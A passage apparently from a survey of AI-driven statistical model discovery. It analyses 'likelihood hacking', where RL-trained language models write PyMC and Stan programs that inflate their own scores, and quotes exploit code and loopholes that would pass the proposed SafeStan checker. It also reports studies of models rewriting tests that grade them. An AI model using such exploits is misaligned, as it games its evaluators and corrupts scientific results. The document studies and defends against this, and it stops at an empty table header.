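In a third program, the added term was −10 log(|θ − 0.5| + 0.000001), which reaches 138 nats when the bias θ is exactly 1/2. The program's author had named it "regularisation". Like a real regulariser, it discourages extreme parameter values, but it does so by adding a large bonus to the score near 1/2, and nothing in the program offsets that bonus.

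A term called "bias_prior" distorted the inference more. It added −10 log(θ + 0.000001), which is 6.9 nats when the bias θ is 1/2 and 69 nats when it is 0.001. With a uniform prior and the flips 1, 1, 0 (two heads and a tail), the exact log score would be about 91 nats and the posterior mean of the bias would be about one in two million, which would mean that the coin almost never lands heads.

Such names make the exploit easier for a reviewer to miss, and Karwowski and colleagues say they camouflage it. But the reward depended only on the computed number, so a misleading name did not earn a higher reward than an honest one. A simpler explanation for the names is that the language model had seen many PyMC programs in which a `pm.Potential` line carries a name like this.

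Two exploits would pass a check that evaluates the added term at a typical parameter value. One added log a − log b, where a and b were probabilities from two separate parts of the model. Suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The ratio a/b is then 1 half of the time, 9 a quarter of the time and 1/9 a quarter of the time. The added term averages 0, but M depends on the average ratio, which is about 2.8. The actual program received 9.83 nats, so its distributions must have been much wider than in this example.

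Another program in the appendix observed the flips twice, first under a Beta(1, 1) distribution and then under a Bernoulli. The extra observation looks like an exploit but didn't change the score, because Beta(1, 1) is uniform with density 1 and so added log 1 = 0. The program still reached the cap because it also contained the −10 log θ term.

An exploit can still score below 0. One program added a bonus of log(d + 1), where d is the number of flips. With three flips, the bonus was log 4, or 1.39 nats. The program scored −0.51 and would have scored −1.90 without the bonus. That score alone would not have raised suspicion, even though M is 4.

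Karwowski and colleagues also include a program that sets each bias to a function of the flip. It takes the log odds of the observed value, divides them by a random positive number, and converts the result back into a probability. The log odds of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity, and dividing them by a positive number doesn't change them. In theory, the program therefore gives every flip a probability of exactly 1, so M is 8.

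### How much of this did training cause?

Karwowski and colleagues say in the published abstract that training drove violations "well above the untrained-model baseline". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the baseline comes from different language models and uses a different measure.

To measure a baseline, Karwowski and colleagues took 200 programs from each of seven untrained models and used a heuristic classifier to check them for signs of an exploit. It flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs, or 0.79%. The rate was 0% for the two largest Qwen models in the comparison and 2% for Mistral 7B, which seldom produced working code. The seven models did not include Qwen3-4B, which they later trained.

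The 0.79% baseline isn't directly comparable with the 4.6% and 3.6% of programs that contained a score term. A score term isn't necessarily an exploit, and those percentages leave out code that failed to run, while the baseline includes it. Only 1,052 of the untrained models' 1,400 programs compiled. If all 11 flagged programs were among them, the baseline is 1.0% of working programs, close to the 1.1% that the exact check flagged during training. The two methods could disagree about individual programs, but these figures don't show a large increase.

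The timing of the exploits also suggests that the language model could write them before training. The catalogue includes one from step 0, before any weights had changed, with a reward of 7.62 nats, and two each from steps 1 and 2. Two updates are unlikely to teach a model an idiom it has never used.

Pooled totals like those in the table can't show whether exploits became more common during training. A convincing test would compute M for several hundred programs from the untrained Qwen3-4B and several hundred from the model at the end of each run, using the same prompts. A control run with a reward that ignores added score terms would also help.

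Even a low rate of exploits is a problem for automated discovery when the search keeps the highest-scoring of many programs. If 0.3% of programs have impossible scores, a batch of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, which will outscore every valid program in the batch. Domke's system could have given all the weight to a single such program if it had not banned free score statements.

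### A regression in Stan

Karwowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with a reward based on held-out data. The task was a regression with one input and one unknown slope. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which wrote Stan programs directly. Each dataset had 8 training points and 8 test points, and for each test point the evaluator computed

reward = log Z(training data and test point) − log Z(training data)

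The final reward is the average over the test points. The arbitrary constant from a flat prior on the slope cancels, as it does in the conditional marginal likelihood. A fixed bonus also cancels because it appears in both terms, so the simplest exploit from the coin experiment would not raise the reward. (Karwowski and colleagues also stopped Stan from dropping constants.) A program can still inflate its reward if its bonus grows with each new data point.

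The most extreme program did this in one line. It computed the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted responses, and added the sum of their squares to the log score:

```stan
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

The further the prediction is from the data, the higher the score. The program got a raw reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. For this program, the reward is roughly the squared residual of a typical test point, so the residuals must have been around 43, while the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 2.3. The score came from extremely steep slopes, and its size depended mainly on the range of slopes the evaluator integrated over. If the response could take any value, M would be infinite.

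This exploit doesn't use the training data, so it works equally well on new points. It clearly shows that a held-out score offers no protection when the program computes it. It is less clear whether the language model was exploiting the reward. With a minus sign in front of the sum, the same line would be a normal likelihood missing only a constant. Karwowski and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.7, which makes the output unusually random, and a lost minus sign is the kind of mistake one would expect. The same idea appeared in batches 10, 28 and 88.

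Other programs multiplied the log density by a negative number, which also rewards bad predictions, or scored the responses twice. The double scoring may have come from the prompts. Karwowski and colleagues used eight system prompts with example programs, and one example scored y twice, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The prompt called this a "compact high-score pattern", but on these data the second scoring line lowers the score. Even with the correct slope, the example would average about −14.4 per point, compared with −3.6 for the first line alone. An honest program with the right slope and noise level would average −2.25, so the typical reward of −2.86 was already close to the best an honest program could achieve.

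Over 200 training steps, the share of groups containing at least one hack trended upward, with a slope of 0.068 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.138). The share of the reward that came from hacks had a slope of 0.014 (−0.007 to 0.036). Both intervals include zero. Counting groups also makes hacking look more common than it was, because a group is counted even if only one of its 16 programs is a hack.

Meanwhile, the language model's output became repetitive. By the end, only about 5% of its programs were distinct, and most were correct regressions with ordinary scores. Karwowski and colleagues report that they couldn't train the model to internalise the high-scoring exploits, even though it kept finding them.

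They also report a PyMC regression program that Qwen3-4B wrote at step 11. The program added log σ − 1 to the score, where σ is the noise level, and a comment described the line as an optional prior to "improve identifiability". The prior on σ was a half-Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite mean, so by the formula for score terms, M (the average of σ/e) is also infinite. However, the term raises the score only if σ is above e, or about 2.72, and lowers it if σ is below that. The program meets the definition of likelihood hacking, but it could just as well be a careless attempt at a prior.

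### Why neither model settled on exploits

An exploit that raises the score by 20 nats, or by 1,841, ought to win easily under reinforcement learning. One reason this didn't happen in the coin runs may be that such exploits were rare. Run 1 had 64 programs with positive rewards in about 145 groups, and run 2 had 42 in about 140. Most groups had none, so in those groups GRPO could only compare honest programs, failures and exploits too small to stand out.

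In the Stan run, the penalties for broken code may have obscured the reward advantage of exploits. Code that didn't compile got −500 at the start of training and −30 at the end, and the listed settings capped rewards at 50. Suppose a group of 16 has four programs that don't compile, eleven honest programs that score −2.9 and one hack that scores 50. At the start of training, the four failures account for most of the standard deviation. The hack gets an advantage of 0.80 and each honest program gets 0.56, so training reinforces both almost equally. With the final penalty, the advantages are 3.0 and 0.19, but by then the model's output may have lost most of its variety. Karwowski and colleagues blame the loss of variety and suggest replaying rare successes or rewarding diversity, but they didn't have time to try either.

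Studies of other code-writing models show that the outcome can depend heavily on the length of training and the choice of model. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the tests that graded their programming solutions. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but for about 10 steps most attempts failed because the new tests rejected the models' own solutions. The models then solved problems honestly until about step 25, when they began rewriting the tests again. This time the new tests always passed, and rewriting them became the dominant strategy. The pattern held in five repetitions for each model, and it came sooner when honest solutions earned less. Steps aren't directly comparable between experiments, but a run of 28 or 29 steps could easily end before such a change. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026)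 found that only two of eight models learned to cheat when GRPO training gave them the chance to edit an arithmetic puzzle or its test. The others got better at the puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned the resistant models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, Qwen2.5-7B went on to cheat in 96% of its final answers. Qwen3-4B, from the same family as the model in the coin experiment, stayed below 20%.

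## Restricting the language so that the score must be a probability

Checking a program's total data mass M takes a million evaluations for twenty coin flips and is infeasible for most real datasets. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose restricting the language so that every program it can express has M = 1. The grammar-based systems of Duvenaud, Saad and their colleagues already had this property, but only because experts had built a small language for each kind of data. Karwowski and colleagues start from a general-purpose language and remove the few constructs that break normalisation.

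### Three rules

Their starting point is an idealised PPL with the sample, observe and score operations, ordinary arithmetic and if-then-else. The safe version adds three restrictions:

1. A program must observe each data point exactly once and can't use its value for anything before that. Afterwards the value is an ordinary variable. Nothing except a data point can be observed.
2. There is no score operation.
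3. A program can observe data only under a normalised distribution. It may mix two distributions with weights that add up to 1, but it may not simply add them.

Together these rules exclude all six dishonest coin programs in the earlier table. The first rule stops a program from observing the flips twice, skipping them, or reading the biases off them. The second excludes the added constants and the so-called regularisers. The third excludes the sum of two copies of a distribution and, in a real PPL, hand-written densities that nobody has shown to integrate to 1.

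The ban on reading a point before observing it is needed even when a program observes each point only once. Suppose a program observes flip a with a 0.99 chance of matching flip b, then observes b with a 0.99 chance of matching a. It observes each flip once, but M = 2 × 0.99² + 2 × 0.01² = 1.96. Statisticians call such a product a pseudo-likelihood and sometimes use it when the real likelihood is too hard to compute. LOO has the same circular form. For three flips and a uniform prior, the products of the leave-one-out probabilities add up to 1.22 over the eight possible sequences, so a LOO total isn't the log probability of the dataset, even for a program that doesn't game the score.

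In the safe language, whichever flip comes first can't depend on the other. If `a` comes first, the program has to give it a probability without using `b`, and may then use `a` to predict `b`. This still allows time series, where each value depends on earlier ones.

A program can also choose between models at random. In one of Karwowski and colleagues' examples, the program tosses a fair coin and then observes y under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 or 10, depending on the toss. Both branches must observe the same data. If y had only two possible values and one branch skipped it, M would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

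Some honest uses of score terms can be rewritten without them. For example, instead of adding log(6θ(1 − θ)) to a uniform prior, the author can write a Beta(2, 2) prior.

### Why M must be 1

The proof is by induction on the structure of the program. It shows that the simplest programs have M = 1 and that every permitted way of combining programs preserves this.

A program that only returns a value or only samples from a prior has no data, and its total probability is 1. A program that observes one data point gives each possible value its density under a normalised distribution, so these densities integrate to 1. For an if-then-else, the program's Z is the average of the two branches' Z values, weighted by the probability of taking each branch. If both branches have M = 1, the whole program does too.

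The remaining case is one program followed by another. Here is a regression that also models its input x:

```
slope = sample(normal(0, 1))
x     = observe(x_data, normal(0, 1))
y     = observe(y_data, normal(slope * x, 1))
```

Write N(v; μ, 1) for the density of v under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and b for the slope. Then

M = ∫∫∫ N(b; 0, 1) N(x; 0, 1) N(y; bx, 1) dy dx db

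Start with the last observation. For any fixed b and x, the integral of N(y; bx, 1) over y is 1, because y appears nowhere else and bx only moves the curve sideways. That factor disappears and leaves

M = ∫∫ N(b; 0, 1) N(x; 0, 1) dx db

The integral over x is also 1, and then only the prior is left, which integrates to 1 as well.

The program uses x twice, once as an observation and once as a predictor. The score still integrates to 1 because the second use comes later and only affects the distribution of y, which integrates to 1 for any x. If the program observed y again, the inner integral would contain N(y; bx, 1)² and come to 0.28 instead of 1. If the distribution of x depended on y, the integral over y would no longer separate from the rest.

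For longer programs, we also integrate over the last data point first and work backwards, which is the chain rule for probabilities in reverse. Most of the technical work in the appendix is showing that we can always change the order of integration like this.

### What an honest score measures

For a program with M = 1, Z is an ordinary probability distribution over datasets, which we can call q. Let h be the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from h to q is

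KL(h ‖ q) = Σ h(y) log [h(y) / q(y)]

with an integral instead of a sum for continuous data. It is the average number of nats by which the true distribution outscores the program on data that really come from h. It is zero if q = h and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q rules out something that can happen.

With M = 1, the log M term drops out of the earlier formula for the average score on new data. The rest follows from averaging log q(y) = log h(y) − log [h(y)/q(y)] over h:

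average of log Z = Σ h(y) log h(y) − KL(h ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on the program, so of two safe programs, the one with the higher average score on new data is always closer to the truth by this measure.

For three flips of a coin whose bias comes from a uniform distribution, the first term is −1.94. The fair-coin program gives each unmixed sequence half its true probability and each mixed one 1.5 times its true probability, so

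KL = 2 × ¼ × log 2 + 6 × (1/12) × log(2/3) = 0.347 − 0.203 = 0.144

and its average score is −2.08.

The result holds only for data that the program's author hasn't seen. The program with the observed flips typed in as biases obeys all three rules, so it would still score highest on those same flips.

### SafePyMC and SafeStan

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers for real languages. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model after the program has built it but before any inference. It rejects any model that has a `pm.Potential` term, a custom log density, or observations that aren't attached to the supplied data.

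No such check can be complete, because a PyMC program is ordinary Python and Python code can alter almost any object while it runs. For example, a program could replace the function that computes a Bernoulli probability, and the model would still appear to contain an ordinary Bernoulli.

The three checks also leave a simpler gap. The program that sets its biases to `0.01 + 0.98 * data["y"]`, which has M = 7.76, does that arithmetic before the model exists. The checker therefore receives a model with the constants 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, which looks just like one with typed-in biases.

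Stan programs are easier to check because the language is much more limited. SafeStan adds the check to Stan's compiler, which examines the program text without running it. The evaluator first names the *protected* variables, normally the outcomes. The main rules are:

- The program must observe each protected variable exactly once, as a whole, under a built-in distribution, and before any other use.
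- It must give each parameter exactly one prior, also before any other use. This excludes Stan's default flat priors.
- It can't use `target +=` or any other command that reads or changes the score or rejects a draw.
- Priors and observations can't be inside loops. They can be inside an if-else only if both branches have the same effect on the parameters and protected data.

Other data, such as predictors, can be used freely but not observed.

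Domke's ban on `target +=` covers part of SafeStan's third rule. In RefineStat, Kanda and colleagues checked that each distribution was valid, but one of their example programs predicted a count C from a formula that contained C. SafeStan's first rule would reject that program because it uses C before observing it.

Stan's failure to rescale a prior that a parameter's limits cut off needs separate treatment, but at least it only lowers the score.

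### How well the checkers did

In some tests, Karwowski and colleagues applied a checker to programs they had already collected. In others, they used it during training, and programs that failed the check lost reward.

| Test | Programs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafePyMC on selected programs | 20 exploits, 1 honest | rejected all 20, accepted the honest one |
| SafePyMC on saved programs | 37,339 | rejected all 116 with a reward above 0 |
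| SafeStan gate, 12 training steps | 4,800, of which 4,550 ran | penalised 8 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, 12 training steps | 9,600, of which 9,203 ran | called 5 likelihood hacking, penalised 3 |
| Exact check of M, three gated runs | 638 sampled | flagged none |
| Exact check of M, six ungated runs | 961 sampled | flagged 11 |

The 20 exploits came from the highest-scoring programs, and banning `pm.Potential` is enough to reject all of them. A text search for that term would have done equally well on this test, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of exploits.

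It provides even less evidence about false alarms, because the only control was a coin with a uniform prior. A checker that rejected 90% of honest programs would still have a one in ten chance of accepting it. False alarms could matter, because the two main training runs produced 1,410 programs with a `pm.Potential` term, all of which SafePyMC would reject, but only 106 programs with a positive reward. Karwowski and colleagues don't say how many of the rest were harmless.

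In the gated SafeStan run, the language model still wrote PyMC, and a converter translated each program into Stan for checking. Five of the eight penalized programs had only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment. The other three had real violations: one changed the score directly, one branched on the data, and one did both. Every working program in this run was translated, but a program that couldn't be translated would have kept its reward without being checked, and the language model could exploit this in a longer run.

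The full compiler check was switched off during this run. Only a text filter and a lighter version of the checker were active, so the programs that passed didn't have the guarantee SafeStan is designed to give.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, read each program and labelled it honest, likelihood hacking, or exploiting the evaluator in some other way. It labelled 9,198 programs honest and five as hacks. The penalty of 100 applied only if the judge's confidence was at least 0.8, so two of the five hacks kept their reward. One penalised program added log(1 + e^(−dn)) to the score. If d is 3, the number of flips, and n is at least 1, this bonus is at most 0.049 nats. The exact check has a threshold of 0.05, so it would have missed the hack that the judge detected from the program's structure.

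The gates issued too few penalties to explain much of the difference between 0 of 638 flagged programs with gating and 11 of 961 without it. Luck alone is also an unlikely explanation, since about seven of the 638 would have been flagged at the ungated rate. If score terms had been as common in the SafeStan run as in the two main ungated runs, about 186 of its 4,550 programs would have contained one, but the checker found two. Eight penalties can't have taught the language model to avoid something it did in 4% of its programs. Either score terms were rare in this run from the start, or they appeared in the ungated runs mostly after step 12.

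Twelve steps is also short, given that models in Wu and Tang's experiments went back to solving problems honestly and then resumed cheating around step 25. The 200-step regression run in Stan was long enough, but its listed penalties cover only programs that were broken or had the wrong form. SafeStan seems to have monitored that run without penalizing the hacks it found.

Karwowski and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings says that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure". The abstract of the full paper says only that the checkers rejected every exploit family discovered, which is closer to the evidence. A proper test would train two sets of models from the same starting point with the same prompts, one with the full check and one without, for long enough that exploits become common in the unchecked set.

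### What the restrictions cost

To see how much modelling the rules would prevent, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models and had a language model translate each into SafeStan. A translation counted as minor if it only rearranged the program without changing the statistics. They then ran both versions and compared the results.

| Source | Models | Unchanged | Minor changes | Compatible |
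| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Betancourt's case studies | 302 | 183 | 82 | 88% |
| *Bayesian Data Analysis* demos | 14 | 9 | 2 | 79% |
| ForestDB | 101 | 20 | 37 | 56% |
| Stan's example models | 538 | 82 | 202 | 53% |
| StanCon talks | 61 | 7 | 25 | 52% |
| PosteriorDB | 147 | 14 | 58 | 49% |
| Total | 1,163 | 315 | 406 | 62% |

The total depends heavily on Betancourt's case studies. Without them, 53% are compatible. In PosteriorDB, the source of the expert programs in most of the discovery experiments, about half are compatible, and fewer than one in ten pass unchanged.

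Another 164 models failed because they use flat or improper priors, and 40 because they contain a mixture, which Stan users have to write by hand with `target +=`. Karwowski and colleagues project that proper priors and a built-in mixture operator would raise the number of compatible models to 925 (79.5%). The mixture operator is straightforward, and their formal language already has one.

Setting the priors is harder than the proposal implies. It calls for very wide proper priors, perhaps added mechanically, which would give every model a valid Z. But an arbitrary default width could then decide which model wins, as it did in Fong and Holmes's regression.

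Most of the remaining 238 models are legitimate too. They include hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time, and capture–recapture models, which estimate the size of an animal population from repeated sightings. Others model the survival of patients, some of whom were still alive when the study ended, or the topics of documents. These models typically compute the likelihood with a special algorithm and add the result to the score. The result may well be a correct probability, but the checker cannot distinguish it from an invented number, so each such likelihood would need its own trusted building block.

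These figures come from models that people wrote without SafeStan in mind. A language model told the rules in advance might find a permitted way to write many of the models that failed here, but nobody has measured this.

### What a normalised score still allows

A program with M = 1 can still be a terrible model or have a prior tailored to the data. The rules also don't prevent cheating that exploits the evaluation around the program.

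The reward in the Stan regression experiment was a difference between two scores, so the program ran once with N = 9 (the training data and a test point) and once with N = 8. Nothing in SafeStan's rules prevents this line, given a proper prior on the slope:

```stan
y ~ normal(beta * X, N > 8 ? 2.3 : 1000);
```

With nine points the noise level is 2.3, which is correct, and with eight it is 1,000. Each version is a proper model with M = 1, but the eight-point version gives the training data such a low score that subtracting it raises the reward from about −2.3 to about 42. The language rules wouldn't detect this, but the separate audit in that experiment would, because it integrates the difference itself over the new point.

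The list of protected variables is another weak point. The instructions for the compatibility study give an example of a minor change in which the original program computes the mean of the outcomes y before observing them. SafeStan forbids this, so the translation supplies a second copy of y as unprotected data and computes the mean from that. The example never uses the mean, but a program with such a copy could use it to predict y with almost no error and still pass every check. M is 1 for any fixed copy, so the theorem is satisfied, but the score is worthless because the evaluator changes the copy whenever y changes. Any of the 406 minor translations that rely on a copy therefore lack the protection even though they follow the rules.

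The divergence result assumes that the data have a density, but rounded measurements don't, because they fall on a limited set of values. Suppose values from 0 to 10 are recorded to one decimal place. A mixture of 101 narrow normal distributions, one centered on each possible value, is a proper density that the formal language permits. With a standard deviation of 0.000001, it scores 8.3 nats per observation, compared with −2.3 for a uniform density from 0 to 10. It contains no more information than the uniform density, and it scores just as high on new data as on the original data. This is the trick from the 2005 forecasting contest. Scoring the probability of the rounding interval instead of the density at a point prevents it.

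Karwowski and colleagues also note that a safe program can have an infinite Z for particular datasets. They consider this harmless because those datasets have probability zero, but that may not be true when the data are rounded. For example, Z can be infinite if the prior on the noise level extends down to zero and an observation is recorded as exactly equal to the predicted mean.

The theorem applies to the exact Z, so a language model could still learn to exploit errors in the estimate. An estimator of Z that is right on average limits the possible gain, because its chance of being too high by k nats or more is at most e^(−k). Among 1,000 programs, the chance that any is overestimated by 12 nats or more is at most 0.6%. An error of 4 or 5 nats is still quite possible, and is often large enough to change which program wins. The harmonic mean estimator does not have this e^(−k) bound.

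The proof also doesn't cover numerical errors, because the idealised language uses exact real numbers. On a computer, a number can overflow or a tiny standard deviation can round to zero, and the reported density may then be infinite. Karwowski and colleagues say that type-checking can't prevent this.

### Why safety researchers want such a language

The paper's main motivation is a proposal for safer advanced AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue against building ever more capable agents that pursue goals in the world, partly because a system trained to maximise a reward may learn to exploit flaws in the reward or take control of it. They propose a *Scientist AI* that has no goals of its own and only answers questions with probabilities.

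The Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data and weights each by its prior times its likelihood. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories. One use Bengio and colleagues intend for it is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. Averaging matters because a system that commits to one explanation may overlook another that fits equally well and predicts a disaster.

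They leave open which language the theories should be in, and Karwowski and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a natural candidate. If the theories were written that way, likelihood hacking would undermine the guardrail. Suppose two theories fit equally well, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it a 0% chance. The average estimate is 45%. If the second theory adds 9.21 nats to its own score, it gets 10,000 times the weight, and the estimated chance of harm falls to 0.009%.

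A prior that favours short theories wouldn't help. At 8 bits per character, the 14 characters of `target += 1e9;` lower the log prior by about 78 nats, while the line adds a billion to the log score. The proposed training method samples theories in proportion to their weight instead of searching for the best one, but that wouldn't help either, because the weight itself would be wrong.

A safe language would remove this failure, but the rest of the proposal is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the inference methods they have in mind have so far worked only on short, specialised theories. Their argument that more computing power brings the answers closer to the correct probabilities also assumes that each theory has a valid likelihood.

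ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funded the work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme grew out of ideas like those in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which calls for AI systems with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. A proof that relies on the world model's probabilities gives little assurance if a program in the model can output a false value for its own likelihood.

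According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, frontier AI advanced faster than expected, and ARIA has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification. One attraction of such tools, programme director David Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), is that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. SafeStan applies the same idea to statistics. Its rules are meant to guarantee M = 1 for every possible dataset, whereas a held-out score samples only a few.

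For scientific models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. M = 1 ensures that the probabilities a program gives to different datasets are consistent with each other, but not that they describe the world. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proving, people will need to focus on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. With SafeStan, that means checking which variables are protected, what else the program can read, and how the evaluator turns Z into a reward.

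## Testing discovered models with criticism and new experiments

SafeStan's rules can guarantee that a score is a genuine probability, but even the best-scoring program in a search may get some feature of the data badly wrong. To check for this, researchers can simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, one feature at a time. They can also run a new experiment and see whether the model predicts the result.

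### Posterior predictive checks

A *posterior predictive check* has four steps:

1. Draw many parameter values from the posterior and use each to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
2. Choose a *test statistic* T, which turns a dataset into one number, such as its largest value.
3. Compute T for every simulated dataset and for the real one.
4. Find the share of simulated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. This share is the *posterior predictive p-value*. If it is close to 0, the model hardly ever produces data like the real data in this respect.

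Suppose a model describes radon levels in 100 houses, using 80 basement measurements and 20 from the first floor. It gets the average for each floor right but uses a single noise level for both. In the data, the standard deviation around the average is 1 in the basement and 0.5 on the first floor. The best single value is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5²) = 0.92. With that value, the average log score is −1.34, compared with −1.28 for a model with the correct two noise levels, a difference small enough that the error is hard to detect from the score alone.

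If T is the standard deviation over all 100 houses, the model passes easily, because the fit has already matched that number. If T is instead the basement standard deviation minus the first-floor one, its value in the real data is 0.5, while the simulated values centre on 0 with a spread of about 0.17. Only about one simulated dataset in a thousand reaches 0.5, so the model fails. This matters because the model's prediction intervals for first-floor radon are nearly twice as wide as they should be.

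### CriticAL: a language model proposes, a test decides

Finding a revealing statistic takes knowledge of both the statistical model and the subject. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gave this job to GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt contained the statistical model's program and a description of the dataset's columns, but not the data or the model's predictions. In most experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 24 statistics as Python functions. Ordinary code computed the p-values, and the language model then turned the significant results into written advice. In BoxLM, by contrast, the language model critic judged the fit directly from scores, means and variances.

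Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, a perfect model has a 71% chance of failing at least one. CriticAL therefore uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The radon p-value of 0.001 would become 0.024, which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

The correction also requires many simulated datasets. For 24 tests at a threshold of 0.01, a p-value must be below about 0.0004 to count as significant. With 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimated p-value is either 0 or at least 0.001. An estimate of 0 is significant at any threshold, so a perfect model could fail about 2% of the time instead of the intended 1%. The published formula also counts only values of T that are too large. If T is far too small, the p-value is close to 1 and the test misses the mismatch.

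To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues simulated data from known models and checked either the true model or a deliberately flawed one, such as a normal distribution for data with heavy tails. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false alarm rate, CriticAL found more real flaws than checks of the mean and variance. Those checks were a weak baseline for heavy tails, because a fitted normal distribution matches the data's mean and variance anyway, while CriticAL proposed kurtosis, which measures the tails.

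In a second experiment, simulated radon levels depended on floor and uranium, and the dataset also included irrelevant columns for county and soil. The initial model left out the floor. Of CriticAL's 20 critiques, five were significant at the 0.01 level, and four of these identified the floor. The fifth correctly identified that the range of predictions was wrong but did not explain why, and the language model that revised the program then added features indiscriminately. A critic that was given the data and the predicted means and variances, but ran no tests, often caused the same problem.

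On real datasets with expert-written programs, revisions based on CriticAL's advice improved the LOO score by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Some of that improvement may come from selection, since the reported program was the best of several revisions by the same score. CriticAL had a smaller advantage over a critic that was given only the program and no test results, beating it on 53% of datasets and losing on 29%. These percentages are consistent with nine wins and five losses on 17 datasets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a language model reread the original program.

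If the prompt included the data, a critic could notice an oddity, write a test for it and get a small p-value even if the oddity were due to chance. Leaving the data out prevents this, but CriticAL then misses problems that are easy to see in the data. On a dataset about mesquite bushes, the model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative, and CriticAL gave poor advice on transforming the data.

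*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system that uses CriticAL's method in a loop. Its critic looks for significant differences between the best cognitive model so far and people's actual responses, and the system then writes new models to try to fix them. Correcting for multiple tests within each round doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating across rounds. Ten rounds at a threshold of 0.05 give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every model is perfect.

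### Experiments that separate models

Two models can pass every check on the existing data and still disagree about an experiment that nobody has run. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. With convenient units and a fixed dose of the drug, the textbook reaction rates at substrate concentration S are

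competing: S / (2 + S)

attaching elsewhere: S / (2 + 2S)

At S = 0.1 the rates are 0.048 and 0.045, too close to distinguish with a noisy measurement. At S = 100 they are 0.98 and 0.50.

The usual way to rank experiments is by *expected information gain* (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment x will bring:

EIG(x) = H(M) − average over outcomes y of H(M | y, x)

H is the entropy and M is the unknown model. With two equally likely models, H(M) is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The information gained from an experiment ranges from zero, if both models predict the same outcomes, to the full 0.69 nats, if the experiment is certain to identify the correct model.

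### BoxingGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents choose experiments and discover models in ten simulated environments. The environments include dugong growth, falcon numbers, patient survival, exam answers, choices between immediate and delayed rewards, and a search for hidden signal sources. In two others, a language model simulates the human participants.

Each environment is a probabilistic program, so the evaluator knows the true model and can estimate the expected information gain (EIG) of any experiment. The evaluator compares the experiments an agent chooses with the best of 100 random ones. To test the agent's understanding, the evaluator has it explain its model in words to a second agent, which must make predictions from the explanation. Gandhi and colleagues also measured the first agent's prediction error.

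Language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, struggled with both choosing experiments and discovering models. Giving the agent an explicit statistical model did not reliably help.

The explanation test is appealing because a useful theory should be easy to pass on. But the second agent may already know the subject, in which case the name of a textbook curve could be a sufficient explanation. Murphy also found that the scores varied too much from run to run, and used only prediction error.

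### The Model Discovery Agent

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent (MDA) combines a pool of models with checks and new experiments. Each round goes like this:

1. Choose the experiment on which the models in the pool disagree most, and run it.
2. Refit the models and update their evidence-based weights.
3. Check the predictions of the model with the highest weight. If its typical error is too large, ask a language model for new candidates.
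4. Fit and weight the new candidates, and drop the weakest models if the pool is too large.

The language model only proposes candidates, and numerical code does everything else. At the end, MDA must predict the results of experiments it never ran.

The disagreement score is a cheap substitute for EIG:

V(x) = Σₘ wₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here wₘ is a model's weight, μₘ(x) its predicted result, and μ̄(x) the weighted average prediction. For the two enzyme models with equal weights, V is about 0.000001 at S = 0.1 and 0.06 at S = 100. Unlike EIG, V has no upper limit. In the chemistry experiments, it also didn't account for larger measurement errors at larger rates, so it was biased towards conditions with high rates.

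The check in step 3 takes the median relative error over the experiments. The median keeps one bad measurement from triggering a search, but with 15 experiments, the model could be badly wrong on seven without raising the median. Murphy acknowledges that this can delay new proposals. In the chemistry version, the check also used data that the model had already fitted, so a surprising result might not trigger proposals until the following round.

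### Rate laws for 57 reactions

ChemBench contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent controls seven conditions, including concentrations, temperature and acidity, and has to find a formula for the reaction rate. A formula passes if its root mean square error in log(1 + rate) is below 0.05 under new conditions. MDA used GPT-5.6 Luna and started with three measurements. The comparison system, LLM-AutoSciLab, combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations.

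| Total measurements | MDA, share passing | LLM-AutoSciLab, share passing |
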